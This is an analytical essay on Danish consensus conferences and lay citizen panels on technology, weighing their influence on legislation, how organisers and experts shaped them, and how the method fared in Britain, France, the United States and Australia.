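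Other conferences have no clear legislative result either. Thirteen citizens met in the parliament building for four days in the autumn of 1993 to discuss infertility. Participedia lists changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as a result, and lists elected officials as having put the changes into effect, but it does not name any decision. It lists no outcomes for the 14-member panel on consumption and the environment in 1997, perhaps only because nobody filled in that section.

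If each of Sclove's three laws came from a separate conference, then about one in seven of the 22 conferences held by September 2002 led to legislation. He offered the laws as examples rather than a complete count, so the share may be higher. Still, he advocated the method and would probably have cited clear examples from the 1990s if he had known of any.

One reason for the concentration in the 1980s may be that gene technology was new and the parties had not yet settled their positions. The Europäische Akademie says assessment is most likely to prompt further action at that stage, before companies have invested heavily. Another reason may be that the "green" majority of those years was unusually willing to restrict technology, with or without advice from a panel.

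### What members of parliament thought

Simon Joss, a researcher on public participation in science, surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post about the conferences and interviewed some of them in depth. His paper, *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), also reports a representative opinion poll on whether the Danish public knew about the conferences.

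Joss concluded that participation should help elected institutions assess technology and should not replace their own assessment. He also thought it more likely to be effective where it had ties to a strong and articulate civil society, meaning associations, unions and campaign groups outside the state.

Sclove reports that the members of parliament he interviewed generally appreciated the conferences, and that several eagerly took conference reports down from their office shelves to show him. So at least some politicians valued the reports enough to keep them. But members who agree to a long interview about consensus conferences are probably more interested in them than their colleagues are. A postal survey can have the same bias, because members decide whether to reply. Politicians also have an incentive to say they listen to citizens, and a member can like the conferences and still vote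 with the party.

Sclove reports that in 1995 surveys, eight years after the first conference, about 35 per cent of Danes were acquainted with the procedure. That is a high figure, since even 22 panels of 16 members would have involved only 352 citizens. Almost everyone who knew of the conferences must have heard about them from the press, at local debates or from other people, and may not have learned anything from them about gene technology.

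Joss's point about civil society fits the events of 1987, when environmental groups and unions were already taking the arguments to meetings around the country. If he is right, such groups account for part of a conference's influence, and an equally good panel would achieve less without them. In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They reached the compatible conclusion that the potential of such panels differs considerably between political systems.

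### The problem of attribution

The Board favoured current topics, and members of parliament could ask for a conference ahead of a decision. Public concern about a technology made it a good subject for the Board and also made legislation more likely. Some laws would therefore have followed conferences even if no politician had read the panels' reports.

The laws themselves also don't prove that the conferences changed policy. All three of Sclove's examples are restrictions, and parliament had shown in 1986 that it was willing to restrict a new technology. The evidence would be much stronger if a panel had persuaded parliament to reverse course. For example, members might have planned to fund research on modified animals and dropped the plan after the conference. Records of the parties' positions in the months before the 1987 vote could show whether that happened.

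Much of the evidence also comes from the people who ran the conferences. For the Danish case, Levidow relied partly on Klüver's published account and on information from Toft, and had not read the original conference reports. Klüver answered many of Sclove's questions and reviewed an earlier document that Sclove's report drew on. Ida-Elisabeth Andersen of the Board commented on an early draft. Several publications that report the same success may therefore depend on the recollections of a few people. They were well placed to know what parliament decided, but it was harder for them to know why, and they had a stake in the answer.

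There is also no comparison case, because each question came before one parliament once. A researcher might have made a rough comparison by following the 13 or 14 shortlisted topics that the Board left out in a typical year and counting how many led to legislation anyway. The comparison would have favoured the conferences, because the Board would have chosen the more promising topics, unless the Board had drawn lots between topics of similar merit. It would still have shown roughly how often parliament acted without the Board's help.

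The Europäische Akademie considers it naive to expect to trace an assessment's findings through to a decision. Policy makers hear from many advisers, select what suits their interests and bargain with each other, and a single study rarely contains an entirely new idea. This is a good reason not to call a conference a failure just because no law mentions it, and to doubt confident claims of success, including the claim that the 1987 panel was responsible for the vote on animals.

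### Was a change in the law the right test?

The organisers reply that the conferences were meant to inform debate, not to bind legislators. Sclove writes that they are not intended to affect public policy directly, although some do. Klüver judged them by their effect on the public. Levidow quotes him as saying, "We initiated a really good assessment process among the public." He saw this as part of the Danish tradition of popular enlightenment. Andersen and Jæger similarly describe the method as a way to establish a dialogue with citizens about technology politics.

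Promoting public debate had been one of the Board's legal duties from the start, so the organisers did not invent this aim after the fact. There is also a good democratic reason for the limit. Unlike members of the Folketing, 14 people whom the Board selected from a pool of volunteers cannot be removed by voters. The TAMI group similarly held that an assessor who tried to prescribe a decision would be overstepping.

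But informing a debate does not rule out influencing decisions. In a later account that Levidow summarises, Klüver recalled that participation was originally meant to empower citizens to challenge policy assumptions and influence decisions. By 2006 he thought it had become one tool of government among others, which policy makers used partly to manage conflict early. The Europäische Akademie warns that people with little power elsewhere often join an assessment hoping to affect a decision, and may call it "pseudo-democratic" if they see no result.

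If the conferences are judged by their effect on public debate, the main proof of success is a better debate, not new laws. There was certainly a lot of debate. Levidow mentions the 500 local meetings, and Sclove counts more than 600 local biotechnology debates that the Board subsidised in the late 1980s and early 1990s, though the two figures probably overlap. Sclove also cites a 1991 European Commission study, which found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their own country's biotechnology policies.

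The Commission's result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the effect of consensus conferences in particular. The Board had held only two conferences on biotechnology by then, in 1987 and 1989, with perhaps 30 lay panellists in total. The information campaign, the union programme and NOAH's meetings must have reached many more people. Danes may also have known more about the subject than other Europeans before any of this began, so a survey of Danish opinion from before 1987 would be a better comparison than other countries.

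Public support for the policy is even harder to interpret than public understanding of it, because Denmark had unusually strict rules on gene technology and a worried public might have approved of them without hearing of a lay panel.

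## How sound were the panels' judgements, and for whom did they speak?

Critics of the consensus conference have asked whether experts and organisers steered the panel, whether its joint document hid disagreement, and whether about 14 volunteers could speak for anyone but themselves. Outsiders can check the expert testimony and the final document, but rarely what the panellists said to each other in private.

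### Environmental economics, May 2003

At a four-day conference in May 2003, the Board asked a lay panel to judge how far politicians should rely on environmental economists' cost–benefit analysis. These economists put a price on things like clean air or a forest so that a government can compare a policy's benefits with its costs. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, examined how far the economists kept their authority. He watched from the audience, analysed the conference documents and later interviewed the Board's project coordinator by telephone. He had no access to the panel's own discussions, and no records of them exist, so he inferred from the final document which experts the panel had found convincing.

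The subject was already political. The right-of-centre government that took office in 2001 had promised "more environment for money" and cut state spending on the environment. In 2002 it created the Institute for Environmental Assessment, which relied largely on cost–benefit analysis. Its director, Bjørn Lomborg, was a statistician well known for disputing environmentalists' claims. Some environmental scientists and left-of-centre politicians suspected that the institute existed to justify the cuts. Lomborg did not attend, but a natural scientist on the expert panel criticised the institute's reports and mentioned its director's politics. Blok thinks this background probably added to the citizens' mistrust.

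Nine of the 19 experts were economists by training, and seven of them specialised in environmental economics. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, a politician, an environmental sociologist, and speakers from the Council of Ethics and a nature conservation organisation. If a panel adopts the view of the largest group of experts, this one should have sided with the economists.

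The two most effective critics both understood the economists' methods. One, an internationally known natural scientist, argued that the economists' idea of uncertainty was too narrow because it left out harms nobody had yet thought of. He advocated the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a serious threat before it has full proof. The panel gave the principle a prominent place in its document.

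The other critic was the sociologist, who had experience with surveys that ask people how much they would pay to protect something in nature. She objected that such surveys treat people as consumers rather than citizens. She also proposed a discount rate of zero. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At 3 per cent, damage of DKK 1 million in 50 years counts as about DKK 228,000 today. At 6 per cent it counts as about DKK 54,000, and at zero it counts in full. Her proposal drew the economists into a debate that showed how much they disagreed with each other, which the panel recorded.

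The economists tried to restore their authority. They told the panel that practitioners agreed on basic principles and methods, and they blamed much of the uncertainty in their figures on gaps in natural science. One said that any number, however uncertain, was better than none if the environment was to count in decisions. Experts also commonly argued that economists supply the facts and politicians the values. The panel partly accepted this division, since it wanted politicians to set the goals of environmental policy. But it also used the division to limit the economists' role, writing that ethical considerations "should not be left to economists".

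The panel concluded that environmental economics could be a useful practical tool under certain conditions. It said that analysts should always state major uncertainties publicly, and that experts from fields such as sociology, psychology and medicine should help design and review the studies. It also wanted economists to settle on a common approach to the discount rate, because it feared that analysts could otherwise manipulate the results. The panel did not ask for lay people to join the reviews.

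Blok judged that environmental economics "barely made it through". The coordinator told him that the citizens had lost some respect for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to their concerns. Some of the economists said in an informal survey afterwards that the citizens "would not listen".

The largest group of experts did not steer this panel, but a single expert, the sociologist, may have. Parts of her presentation reappeared almost word for word in the panel's document. Blok takes this as a sign of her credibility, but also says she made the best use of the conference's theatrical side. Without a record of the private discussions, it is impossible to know whether the panel tested her arguments or was just impressed by her. The panel did ask for an agreed discount rate instead of adopting her rate of zero, which suggests some independence. Her objections were also serious and have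 a long history in political philosophy. Blok considers several of the panel's recommendations reasonable, though he admits his account is not neutral about environmental economics.

### What the organisers decided

The organisers' influence was harder to see. The coordinator told Blok that the Board had deliberately asked about the strengths and weaknesses of environmental economics instead of holding a debate for or against it. The briefing material opened with the assumption that the discipline would become more influential. The panel could still have rejected environmental economics, but that would have seemed politically naive when the government was already committed to it. Blok thinks this framing is an important reason the panel answered "yes, but", though he does not accuse the Board of bias.

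He also notes that earlier consensus conferences had given the same kind of answer. The 1999 panel on genetically modified foods, for example, asked for strict conditions but not a complete ban. This weakens his explanation, because those panels had different briefing material. The format itself may encourage conditional approval. People who must agree on a text by the next morning can usually agree on a list of conditions, even if some would have preferred a plain yes and others a plain no.

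The choice of experts also limited the views a panel heard. The 2003 conference had no self-declared ecological economist, although Denmark had several, one of them internationally recognised. Ecological economics is a school close to environmental economics, but it starts from the economy's dependence on nature. Almost nobody at the conference questioned the idea of nature as a kind of capital, which underlies environmental economics. Blok concedes that nobody can know whether the panel would have judged differently if someone had.

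Bruun Jensen (2005), in *Citizen Projects and Consensus-Building at the Danish Board of Technology*, studied a consensus conference while serving on its expert panel. Blok cites him on the Board's attempts to screen out "hidden experts" who applied for places on the lay panel. Blok also draws on his work to criticise how the Board saw itself, arguing that the language of free consensus-building hides the politics of framing a subject and selecting experts. On this account, the Board's staff had partly produced agreement before the panel met, by deciding who counted as a lay person and whom the panel would hear.

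Bruun Jensen and Blok both want expert panels to stay varied and think politicians and experts should take the citizens' conclusions more seriously. Blok says he reached his conclusions independently, which makes them more credible. He also warns that a researcher who joins an expert panel may lose critical distance.

Every organiser has this kind of influence, because somebody has to prepare the material and invite the speakers. The Board tried to limit it by using a planning group with differing views and giving the panel the right to ask for other experts. In 2003 the resulting mix of speakers was varied enough that the economists faced well-informed opposition.

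### Who defines the problem

Levidow thinks the earlier choice of how to define the problem matters more, because whoever makes it also decides which parts lay people may judge and which belong to experts. If the problem is how to make genetically modified crops safe or acceptable, citizens can propose conditions and experts can assess the risks, but the discussion excludes whether agriculture should develop in a different direction.

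By the late 1990s, Danish environmental groups were demanding alternatives to both genetic modification and intensive farming. Levidow says the 1999 panel's proposals on corporate control and ethics challenged the limits of EU legislation at the time, but that such public demands mostly led to stricter regulation of physical risks.

On this evidence, the framing did not stop the panel from raising questions about power and ethics. It seems to have had more effect afterwards, when officials could act on the points that fitted existing rules and leave the rest. The vote on animals after the 1987 conference is an exception.

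Any question leaves something out, so any conference can be accused of narrow framing. The criticism is more useful when the critic names a better question the organisers could have asked. The Board sometimes asked such questions itself. Its conferences on infertility and on consumption and the environment started from a problem in society rather than a particular technology.

### Agreement and dissent

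A lay panel had to find wording that all its members could accept. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, use "consensusing" to mean actively seeking agreement in society and expecting to reach it. They discuss critics such as the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that conflict is unavoidable in democratic politics and that a declared consensus always excludes someone. Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, two scholars of science and society, ask why a consensus should help policy makers more than an account of where people disagree.

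Agreement is easiest when everyone sees the same problem. Horst and Irwin give the example of genetically modified food. People might agree on it if the only issue were how much risk to accept and everyone trusted the same methods for measuring it. But if one person worries about allergies and another about corporate power, evidence that satisfies the first may be irrelevant to the second.

Horst and Irwin, who do not reject consensus, argue that in Denmark it stands for an ideal of the common good, in which people set aside their own interests and consider what is best for the whole community. They connect this ideal with Grundtvig. It depends on a shared sense of who "we" are, and they admit that it can seem exclusionary to people with other cultural and ethnic perspectives. A panellist who feels like an outsider may therefore find it harder to object.

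The Danish final documents made little room for minority views. The 1999 document and the 2003 statement were both consensus texts, and Blok assumes that the citizens reached the 2003 one through negotiation and compromise. Readers cannot tell which recommendations everyone strongly supported and which some members merely tolerated. Even a count of the members who had doubts about each recommendation would have helped.

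The Danish Council of Ethics, an expert committee, was also supposed to give advice based on consensus, but according to Horst and Irwin its members found this very difficult on controversial issues. Many of its recommendations therefore set out areas of dissent as well as agreement. The Council's experience suggests that the lay panels' unanimity came partly from their deadline and format, though experts with established positions may also find compromise harder.

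Disagreement between experts was much more visible. Blok suggests that consensus conferences are also "expert dissent conferences", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John O'Neill. The 1999 and 2003 panels both reported how the experts disagreed. An account of that disagreement may be more useful to a member of parliament than the citizens' agreement, because an expert committee's report can make a disputed question look settled.

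Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, distinguishes uncertainty, where nobody can give reliable probabilities, from ambiguity, where people disagree about what counts as harm. More research may reduce uncertainty, but it cannot determine whether damage to health matters more than damage to rural livelihoods. Stirling warns that public engagement aimed at a settled verdict can close down debate as much as a narrow risk assessment does. He proposes that participants instead map the alternative paths and the political implications of each.

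His general argument does not come from a study of Danish panels, but it fits the dispute over genetically modified food well. However, a map of alternatives puts less pressure on politicians than a clear recommendation does, because a minister can choose almost any option on it and claim that citizens considered it reasonable. A panel could avoid much of this problem by making recommendations and recording dissent from them.

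Agreement within a panel would not have ended the wider dispute either. In the 104 newspaper pieces she studied, Horst found four views of social order, sometimes more than one in the same piece. Each view came with a different idea of what public debate is for.

| View of society | Pieces | What public debate should do | Why its holders might reject the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order with fixed roles and principles | 50 | Teach people the right principle, often a scientific one | People still need more information |
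| A market of individual interests | 24 | Let people negotiate a compromise | The organisers left out an important interest |
| Ordinary people against a corrupt elite | 38 | Expose the elite and set limits on it | The elite has found a new form of manipulation |
| A chaos that nobody can put right | 5 | Nothing, because debate is a show put on by elites | The powerful will do as they like anyway |

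Horst argues that calls for more debate partly calm a controversy because they seem to promise that it will be settled later. She studied newspaper opinion, which favours conflict, and not the conferences themselves. But the table shows why a unanimous panel could please people with one view of society and leave others unmoved.

### What 14 people can show

A consensus conference would be nearly useless as an opinion poll. Suppose the Board had drawn 14 people at random and asked each privately whether they accepted a technology. If half of the population accepted it, the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance from one sample to the next, would be √(0.5 × 0.5/14), or about 0.134. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 26 percentage points either way.

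If seven of the 14 panel members said yes, the true share among all Danes could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent. A poll would need almost 1,070 people to reduce the margin of error to three percentage points. If 60 per cent of Danes accepted the technology, a random panel of 14 would still lack a majority in favour about 31 per cent of the time. About 23 per cent of such panels would have no member from a minority that made up 10 per cent of the population.

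The real panels were not random samples either. Only a small fraction of those invited applied, and they probably had more time and more interest in the subject than the rest. A larger panel of volunteers would have had the same bias.

The Board tried to correct for this by choosing a mixed panel from the applicants, but a panel of about 14 was too small to mirror the population. Two genders, three age groups, three levels of education and five regions already make 90 combinations. The Aarhus area, for example, was heavily overrepresented on the 1999 panel. The Co-Intelligence Institute, which promotes such methods, therefore claims too much when it calls the panels "demographically (not politically) representative".

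The panel's unanimity doesn't make it a better poll, because by the end its members had spent days influencing each other. Their joint document is closer to one considered answer than to 14 separate ones.

Defenders of the method reply that a panel is meant to show how people reason once they are informed, not to measure public opinion. Most Danes had not read the briefing material or questioned the experts, so a poll could not have shown what they would think if they had. A panel can show which questions matter to people outside the field, which expert claims they find weak after questioning, and whether people with different backgrounds can accept a common position. One panel is enough to show that such a position exists, but not how many other people would accept it. For these purposes, a varied membership matters more than one that matches the population exactly, because a single member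 can raise an issue that the experts have overlooked.

Levidow accepts that panels may be unrepresentative but questions why critics emphasise this so much. In his view, the criticism implies that truly representative participants could guide government decisions, as if the government had no agenda of its own and were not accountable to an elected parliament.

It is reasonable to claim that the panellists usually had no professional stake in the subject, but hard to accept that they were unbiased. The second, more ambitious defence has roots in the Danish criticism of science that began in the late 1960s. According to Horst and Irwin, critics then presented lay people as the only unbiased participants in debates about technology, because experts owed allegiance to their own fields. But lay people also have jobs, illnesses and political convictions, and a panellist with a sick child may care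 a great deal about gene therapy.

The claim that the panels' reasoning was informed also needs evidence. If a panel's conclusions come from the evidence it heard, a second panel with the same material and experts should reach broadly similar ones. The conferences of 1999 and 2003 each had only one panel, so nobody can separate the effect of the evidence from that of the particular members and their facilitator. A member of the Folketing who read the 2003 statement therefore had good reason to weigh its recommendations by the arguments for them rather than treat them as the judgement of the Danish people.

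## What happened when other countries held consensus conferences?

Danish lay panels reported to politicians who knew the procedure. According to Goodin and Dryzek, Danes expected parliament and the political parties to respond explicitly to a panel's recommendations, though no law required it. Many of the countries that borrowed the consensus conference adopted its preparatory weekends, expert hearings and joint document, but nobody there was waiting for the panel's recommendations.

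*Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999) lists at least 19 conferences in 12 countries outside Denmark by the end of 1999. The earliest was in the Netherlands in 1993, on the genetic modification of animals. Austria held one in 1997 on ozone pollution from car traffic, and Switzerland held one in 1998 on electricity. But 12 of the 19 dealt with genetic technologies, and 10 of those 12 dealt with modified organisms in food and farming.

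Marris and Joly doubt that so many governments suddenly became keen to hear from citizens. Governments with little earlier interest in public participation turned to lay panels once their usual procedures could no longer settle the dispute over gene technology. Denmark held its conference in 1987, when people could still debate the technology's direction. By 1996, American farmers were growing modified soya, maize and cotton on a large scale, and the crops were reaching the world market. Marris and Joly admit that the difference between Denmark and the later cases is one of degree, since campaign groups had started a public debate in Denmark before 1987 too.

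### Britain: plant biotechnology, 1994

Staff at London's Science Museum proposed the first British conference, and the research council for biotechnology and biology hesitated before paying for it. Levidow (2009), in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology*, recounts that the choice of subject persuaded the council, which thought genetically modified crops were "the least contentious" part of biotechnology and much safer to discuss than modified animals. The same lack of controversy led civil servants to object, because crops were not a subject of policy debate at the time.

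The conference took place at Regent's College, London, in November 1994. The 16 panel members included a road sweeper, an airline pilot, an A-level student and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's course text *Consensus Conferences*. The organisers spent 18 months and £86,000 on the conference and employed a full-time media officer. *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston, 1998) counts 128 press reports and 25 radio broadcasts resulting from the London conference.

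The steering committee quarrelled over who counted as an expert, and two members tried and failed to keep "extreme" opponents of biotechnology off the list. According to observers cited by Levidow, the chairman of the hearings tended to treat supporters of the technology as knowledgeable about every aspect of it, while campaigners had to prove that they knew anything. Among themselves, panel members worried about who controlled research and who would monitor the crops. The organisers told them to write a single report with no minority views, and the final text reduced the question of control largely to safety rules and patents.

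The panel wrote that biotechnology could change the world if society made the most of its benefits and kept its risks down. It called British regulation among the most stringent but saw room for improvement. It opposed any extension of patent rights, contrary to government policy, and wanted compulsory labels on modified food. Because the document listed both benefits and conditions, it could be read as support for the technology or as disagreement with the government. The organisers announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support". A campaign group, the Genetics Forum, published excerpts under the title "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel differed from the government.

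Parliament had no relevant decision to make, and the director of its technology office had only a seat on the steering committee. Officials at the environment ministry did see a use for the panel's report. They thought it would help them defend their procedures against industry and other ministries, which were pressing for lighter regulation. Nobody had planned this use, and it protected existing rules rather than adding the new ones the panel proposed.

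A few years later, genetically modified crops became one of the most contentious subjects in British politics. In 2000 a House of Lords committee recommended that direct dialogue with the public become a normal part of science policy. *Consuming, Engaging and Confronting Science* (Elam and Bertilsson, 2002) connects such proposals with a new interest in Denmark and the Netherlands as precedents. But the national debate on the crops that the government sponsored in 2003, "GM Nation?", was far larger than a lay panel. It consisted of about 675 open meetings, which drew over 20,000 people, and ten small groups that met on two separate days.

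Most participants were critical or sceptical, and an industry coalition complained that activists had hijacked the meetings. The government kept its policy of judging each crop separately and added measures on labelling, consumer choice and the separation of modified from other crops. Goodin and Dryzek count this as influence, because the government had wanted to move policy in favour of modified crops but failed to. Large open meetings avoid the criticism that a 16-member panel is too small, but the industry complaint shows that people can still dispute whom the participants represent.

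### France: modified crops, 1998

The French government called its conference to get out of a difficulty over genetically modified maize. France had sponsored the European application for an insect-resistant variety. In February 1997 the government allowed companies to import and sell the maize but did not allow French farmers to grow it. The chair of the government's expert committee resigned the next day. A left-green government came to power that spring. In November it permitted cultivation and, in the same press release, promised a public debate on the Danish model. It would approve no modified plants other than maize until that debate was over.

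The pause suited ministers, who were under pressure from both sides. The European Commission and the United States were pressing France to let in more modified products, while the Greens, who were in the coalition, had campaigned against them. Marris and Joly add that the government expected the conference to show Washington that French reluctance came from public opinion and not from protectionism. But the Americans would not wait indefinitely, so the government promised a result before July 1998. That gave the organisers six months, about half the time the Danish Board considered necessary. The conference took place in June, during the football World Cup that France was hosting.

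Eight environmental, farming and consumer groups accused the government of presenting a *fait accompli*, because it had permitted the maize before consulting the public. Industry representatives also thought the timing undermined the exercise, but did not say so publicly.

The French parliament's technology-assessment office, OPECST, organised the conference. Its steering committee chose only scientists to brief the panel or testify, but the panel often challenged them. The panel concluded that control by multinational companies could threaten farmers' independence and that modified rapeseed was known to spread through pollen and seed, but also that modified crops could benefit European agriculture. It asked for public research on ecological risks, a way to trace modified ingredients through the food chain, proper labels, and a role for citizens in scientific advice. Some members wanted a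 moratorium until the state had met these conditions. The panel's document recorded that only some members held this view, whereas the British document left out such disagreement.

The government announced stricter approval criteria, broader scientific expertise and independent research on risk. Levidow thinks policy was already moving that way, but that the panel strengthened measures that some in the government had not accepted. This is more than the British panel achieved, but it is also close to what the government needed. Ministers never explained how the conference would affect their decisions, so nobody could accuse them of ignoring it.

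The panel's proposal on scientific advice fared worse. It wanted a citizens' commission inside the scientific advisory committee, but OPECST recommended keeping the two apart. OPECST's president, who had attended the hearings, presented his own position as taking the citizens' fears and concerns into account. The panel's official organiser thus had both access to parliament and the authority to restate what the panel had said. A lay panel can guard against this by presenting its own text directly to legislators, and a sponsor can help by promising to answer each recommendation in writing.

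### The United States: telecommunications, 1997

The first American consensus conference took place 18 months after Congress closed OTA, and no legislature or agency had asked for it. Sclove's Loka Institute organised it with a programme at Tufts University near Boston, a state humanities foundation, the magazine *Technology Review* and several others. The National Science Foundation was involved, but the budget was only about $64,000.

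The organisers bought 2,000 random telephone numbers in Greater Boston, and student volunteers called about half of them. The calls yielded 125 possible participants, nine of whom became panellists. Staff found the other six through posters and community activists, because they wanted a mix of races, ages, schooling and experience with computers. Six of the 15 panellists had no experience with computers. Every panellist received $100 a day for seven days, and some told Guston's interviewers that the payment had mattered in their decision to take part.

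Planners and witnesses were poorly separated, as six of the 12 steering committee members, including Sclove, also testified as experts. The organisers had also sent possible panellists an article by Sclove on the promise of consensus conferences. But seven of the 16 experts came from companies, so the panel probably did not hear only from people who shared his outlook.

The Boston conference opened on 2 April. The organisers could not afford to keep the experts for all three days, so they dropped the session in which a Danish panel questions all its witnesses together. Sclove regretted this in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, because that session lets panellists test the experts' claims against each other and so improve their own judgement. The panel finished a four-page statement on internet access, education, rules for online content and the governance of new technology.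 The *Boston Globe* columnist who covered the conference thought the statement leaned left, and singled out a demand that telecommunications companies give up some of their profits to widen access.

Guston then asked what a sponsor could expect from such an event. He looked for changes in public decisions, changes in policy makers' thinking, lessons for the experts and organisers, and lessons for the panellists and the wider public. Seven to nine months after the conference, his graduate students interviewed 37 people by telephone, including 14 of the 15 panellists.

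None of Guston's respondents could name a law, a budget or a regulation that the panel had changed, and he calls this the point on which they agreed most. Several thought the topic was too broad. Congress had also passed a major telecommunications act in 1996, which left only detailed work for regulators. The panel's only formal links to the federal government were an aide to a Democratic congressman, whose party had lost control of Congress, and a liaison officer at a federal agency. Three congressional staff members received the panel's statement, and none reported passing it beyond their immediate office.

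The panellists had some responsibility for this. Staff briefed them on forthcoming legislation, and they chose to discuss other things. A lay panel that controls the questions can avoid the subjects politicians are about to decide. In Denmark the Board reduced this risk by choosing current topics before it recruited anyone. The Boston organisers also had a current topic in mind, but it was so broad that the panel could avoid every pending decision within it.

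The panellists did learn a good deal, by their own account:

| What the 14 panellists reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications | 9 |
| Understood the country's technological issues differently or better | 12 |
| Learned about the policy process and citizens' role in it | 9 |
| Felt more able to influence public decisions | 4 |
| Were dissatisfied with the final report | 5 |
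| Would very likely take part again | 14 |

These figures come from people's recollections months after the conference, and Guston had no measurements from before it for comparison. The low figure for influence is perhaps the most credible, because people who had enjoyed the experience had no reason to understate its influence. One steering committee member had "no doubt" that the panellists felt more empowered. Twelve of the 14 thought such panels could help rebuild trust between citizens and government, but some added that the government would have to act on the results.

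Of the 20 experts and organisers whom the students interviewed, 11 said they had learned something about citizen participation and only three said they had learned anything about telecommunications. Many had already favoured participation and felt that the experience confirmed their view. The method also spread a little. A steering committee member briefed three federal agencies, two foundations showed interest but found no money, and students at McMaster University in Canada ran their own small panel on whether every student should have to own a laptop.

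Guston judged the panel a success as a demonstration. He warned that once organisers have shown the method works, continuing without seeking influence would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

### The American forum of 2008

American organisers continued to demonstrate the consensus conference. By 2010, universities and non-profit organisations had adapted European participatory methods at least 16 times in the United States, according to Sclove. Hamlett's *Consensus Conferences* describes about fifteen American conferences as part of research on public deliberation. Researchers who study how lay people deliberate need a panel, a subject and a record, but they don't need politicians to read the conclusions.

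In 2003 Congress gave consensus conferences some official standing in the United States. Its act on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, listed them among the ways the responsible agency could ensure that research took account of ethical, legal and environmental concerns. Unlike the Danish Act of 1995, the American act did not create a permanent body to hold them regularly.

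The National Citizens' Technology Forum followed in 2008 and was the first consensus conference to cover the whole United States. It tested whether a procedure designed for people in one room in a small country would work for people spread over three time zones. Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, conclude that the procedure worked and was compatible in practice with American political norms. They call the forum a proof of concept for involving the public in decisions about emerging technologies.

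Organisers of the 1997 panel had used almost the same words. The forum did show something new, because distance had been a serious objection to using the method in so large a country. But eleven years after Boston, the question was still whether Americans could hold a consensus conference. A test of feasibility cannot show whether an American agency would change a decision because of one.

### Similar advice, different uses

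Lay panels in different countries gave their governments fairly similar advice. In *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics*, Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues (2009) compared panels and other citizen forums on genetically modified food. They found that citizens almost always recommended more caution than governing elites favoured, regardless of how the forums originated. They call the elites' general confidence in technology "Promethean", after Prometheus, who gave people fire in Greek myth.

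An Australian panel held in March 1999, the same month as the Danish and Canadian panels on food biotechnology, is a typical case. It recommended caution but not a ban or a moratorium. There had been little public debate in Australia beforehand, but newspapers and broadcasters covered the panel heavily, and legislators later cited it. A representative of the biotechnology company Monsanto, in Goodin and Dryzek's account, patronised the citizens by treating them as people who needed reassurance. They were so hostile to him that he gave up his reserved seat on the floor and sat in the balcony when the panel delivered its report. Monsanto afterwards changed how it communicated with the public. This resembles the Danish story of Novo Nordisk and its research strategy, though changing its communications costs a company much less than changing its research.

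If panels reach similar conclusions but have different effects, the explanation must lie largely outside the panels. Dryzek and Tucker look for it in the political system. They compared conferences on genetically modified food by who had set up each one, how legitimate people thought it was, and how it affected policy and public debate.

They call Denmark "actively inclusive", which fits a state that paid environmental groups and unions to take part in the debate over gene technology. The panel there had an integrative purpose, as one contribution to ordinary policy making. They call France "exclusive" because officials and experts keep most decisions to themselves, and the government used the panel as a management tool. They call the United States "passively inclusive" because groups may organise and lobby freely, but the state does not seek them out. Advocates there use a panel's conclusions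 to support their case.

The British conference and the 1997 American panel are useful tests because that comparison did not cover them. The good fit of the 1998 French conference is weak evidence, since it was one of the cases compared.

| Conference | Organiser | Official addressee | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1994 | Science Museum, with research council money | None with a decision to make | Officials saw it as a defence against deregulation |
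| France, 1998 | Parliament's technology-assessment office | Parliament and government | Measures in the direction policy was already taking |
| United States, 1997 | Private groups and universities | None | No change in policy; interest in the method |

The 1997 American panel fits fairly well. Advocates organised and used it, although they promoted the lay panel itself more than anything the panellists had said about telecommunications. The British conference is harder to classify. The research council wanted the public to understand biotechnology better and support it more, which is a managerial aim. The Genetics Forum then used the report for advocacy, and environment officials used it in an argument with other ministries. One conference in one political system had at least three uses, so the labels describe only a tendency.

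Timing probably matters as well. Denmark remained an inclusive country throughout the 1990s, yet the laws that Sclove credits to its consensus conferences followed conferences held in the late 1980s. The Boston panel reported after Congress had already legislated, and the British panel reported when Parliament had no legislation on the subject to consider.

Dryzek and Tucker's argument still holds in a weaker form. An inclusive state is more likely to create a body like the Board, and such a body is more likely to hold a conference at the right moment. But with only one conference per country, we cannot tell how much of the effect comes from the political culture and how much from the organiser. A country with an unpromising political culture might still get good results from a well-placed organiser.

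As a statutory body, the Board already had staff, a yearly choice of topics and readers in parliament, and it could arrange local debates after a conference. One-off organisers have to find these things each time. The British organisers needed 18 months to set up something comparable for one event. The Boston organisers could not pay their experts to stay, and did little more to attract the media than hold a press conference. Guston expected that regular panels under an established institution would get more coverage, and that it would focus on the subject rather than the novelty. A one-off panel does benefit from novelty, though, which must fade with repetition. The *Globe* columnist said that lay people pronouncing on complex technology had a "man bites dog" quality.

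The French case shows the limits of basing a consensus conference in an official institution. OPECST was a permanent office of parliament, but this was the country's first consensus conference, and the government had set the timetable for its own reasons. A permanent office helps a lay panel most when it also chooses the timing and when politicians are used to responding to such panels.

### World Wide Views on Global Warming, 2009

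The Board's most ambitious project abroad was World Wide Views on Global Warming, which it coordinated in 2009. The project gathered the views of lay citizens around the world ahead of the United Nations climate talks in Copenhagen that December, and it had no parliament to address. Sclove calls it the first participatory technology assessment to encompass the globe. He advised its secretariat on the American side, so he had a stake in its reputation, and his description is about its reach rather than its results.

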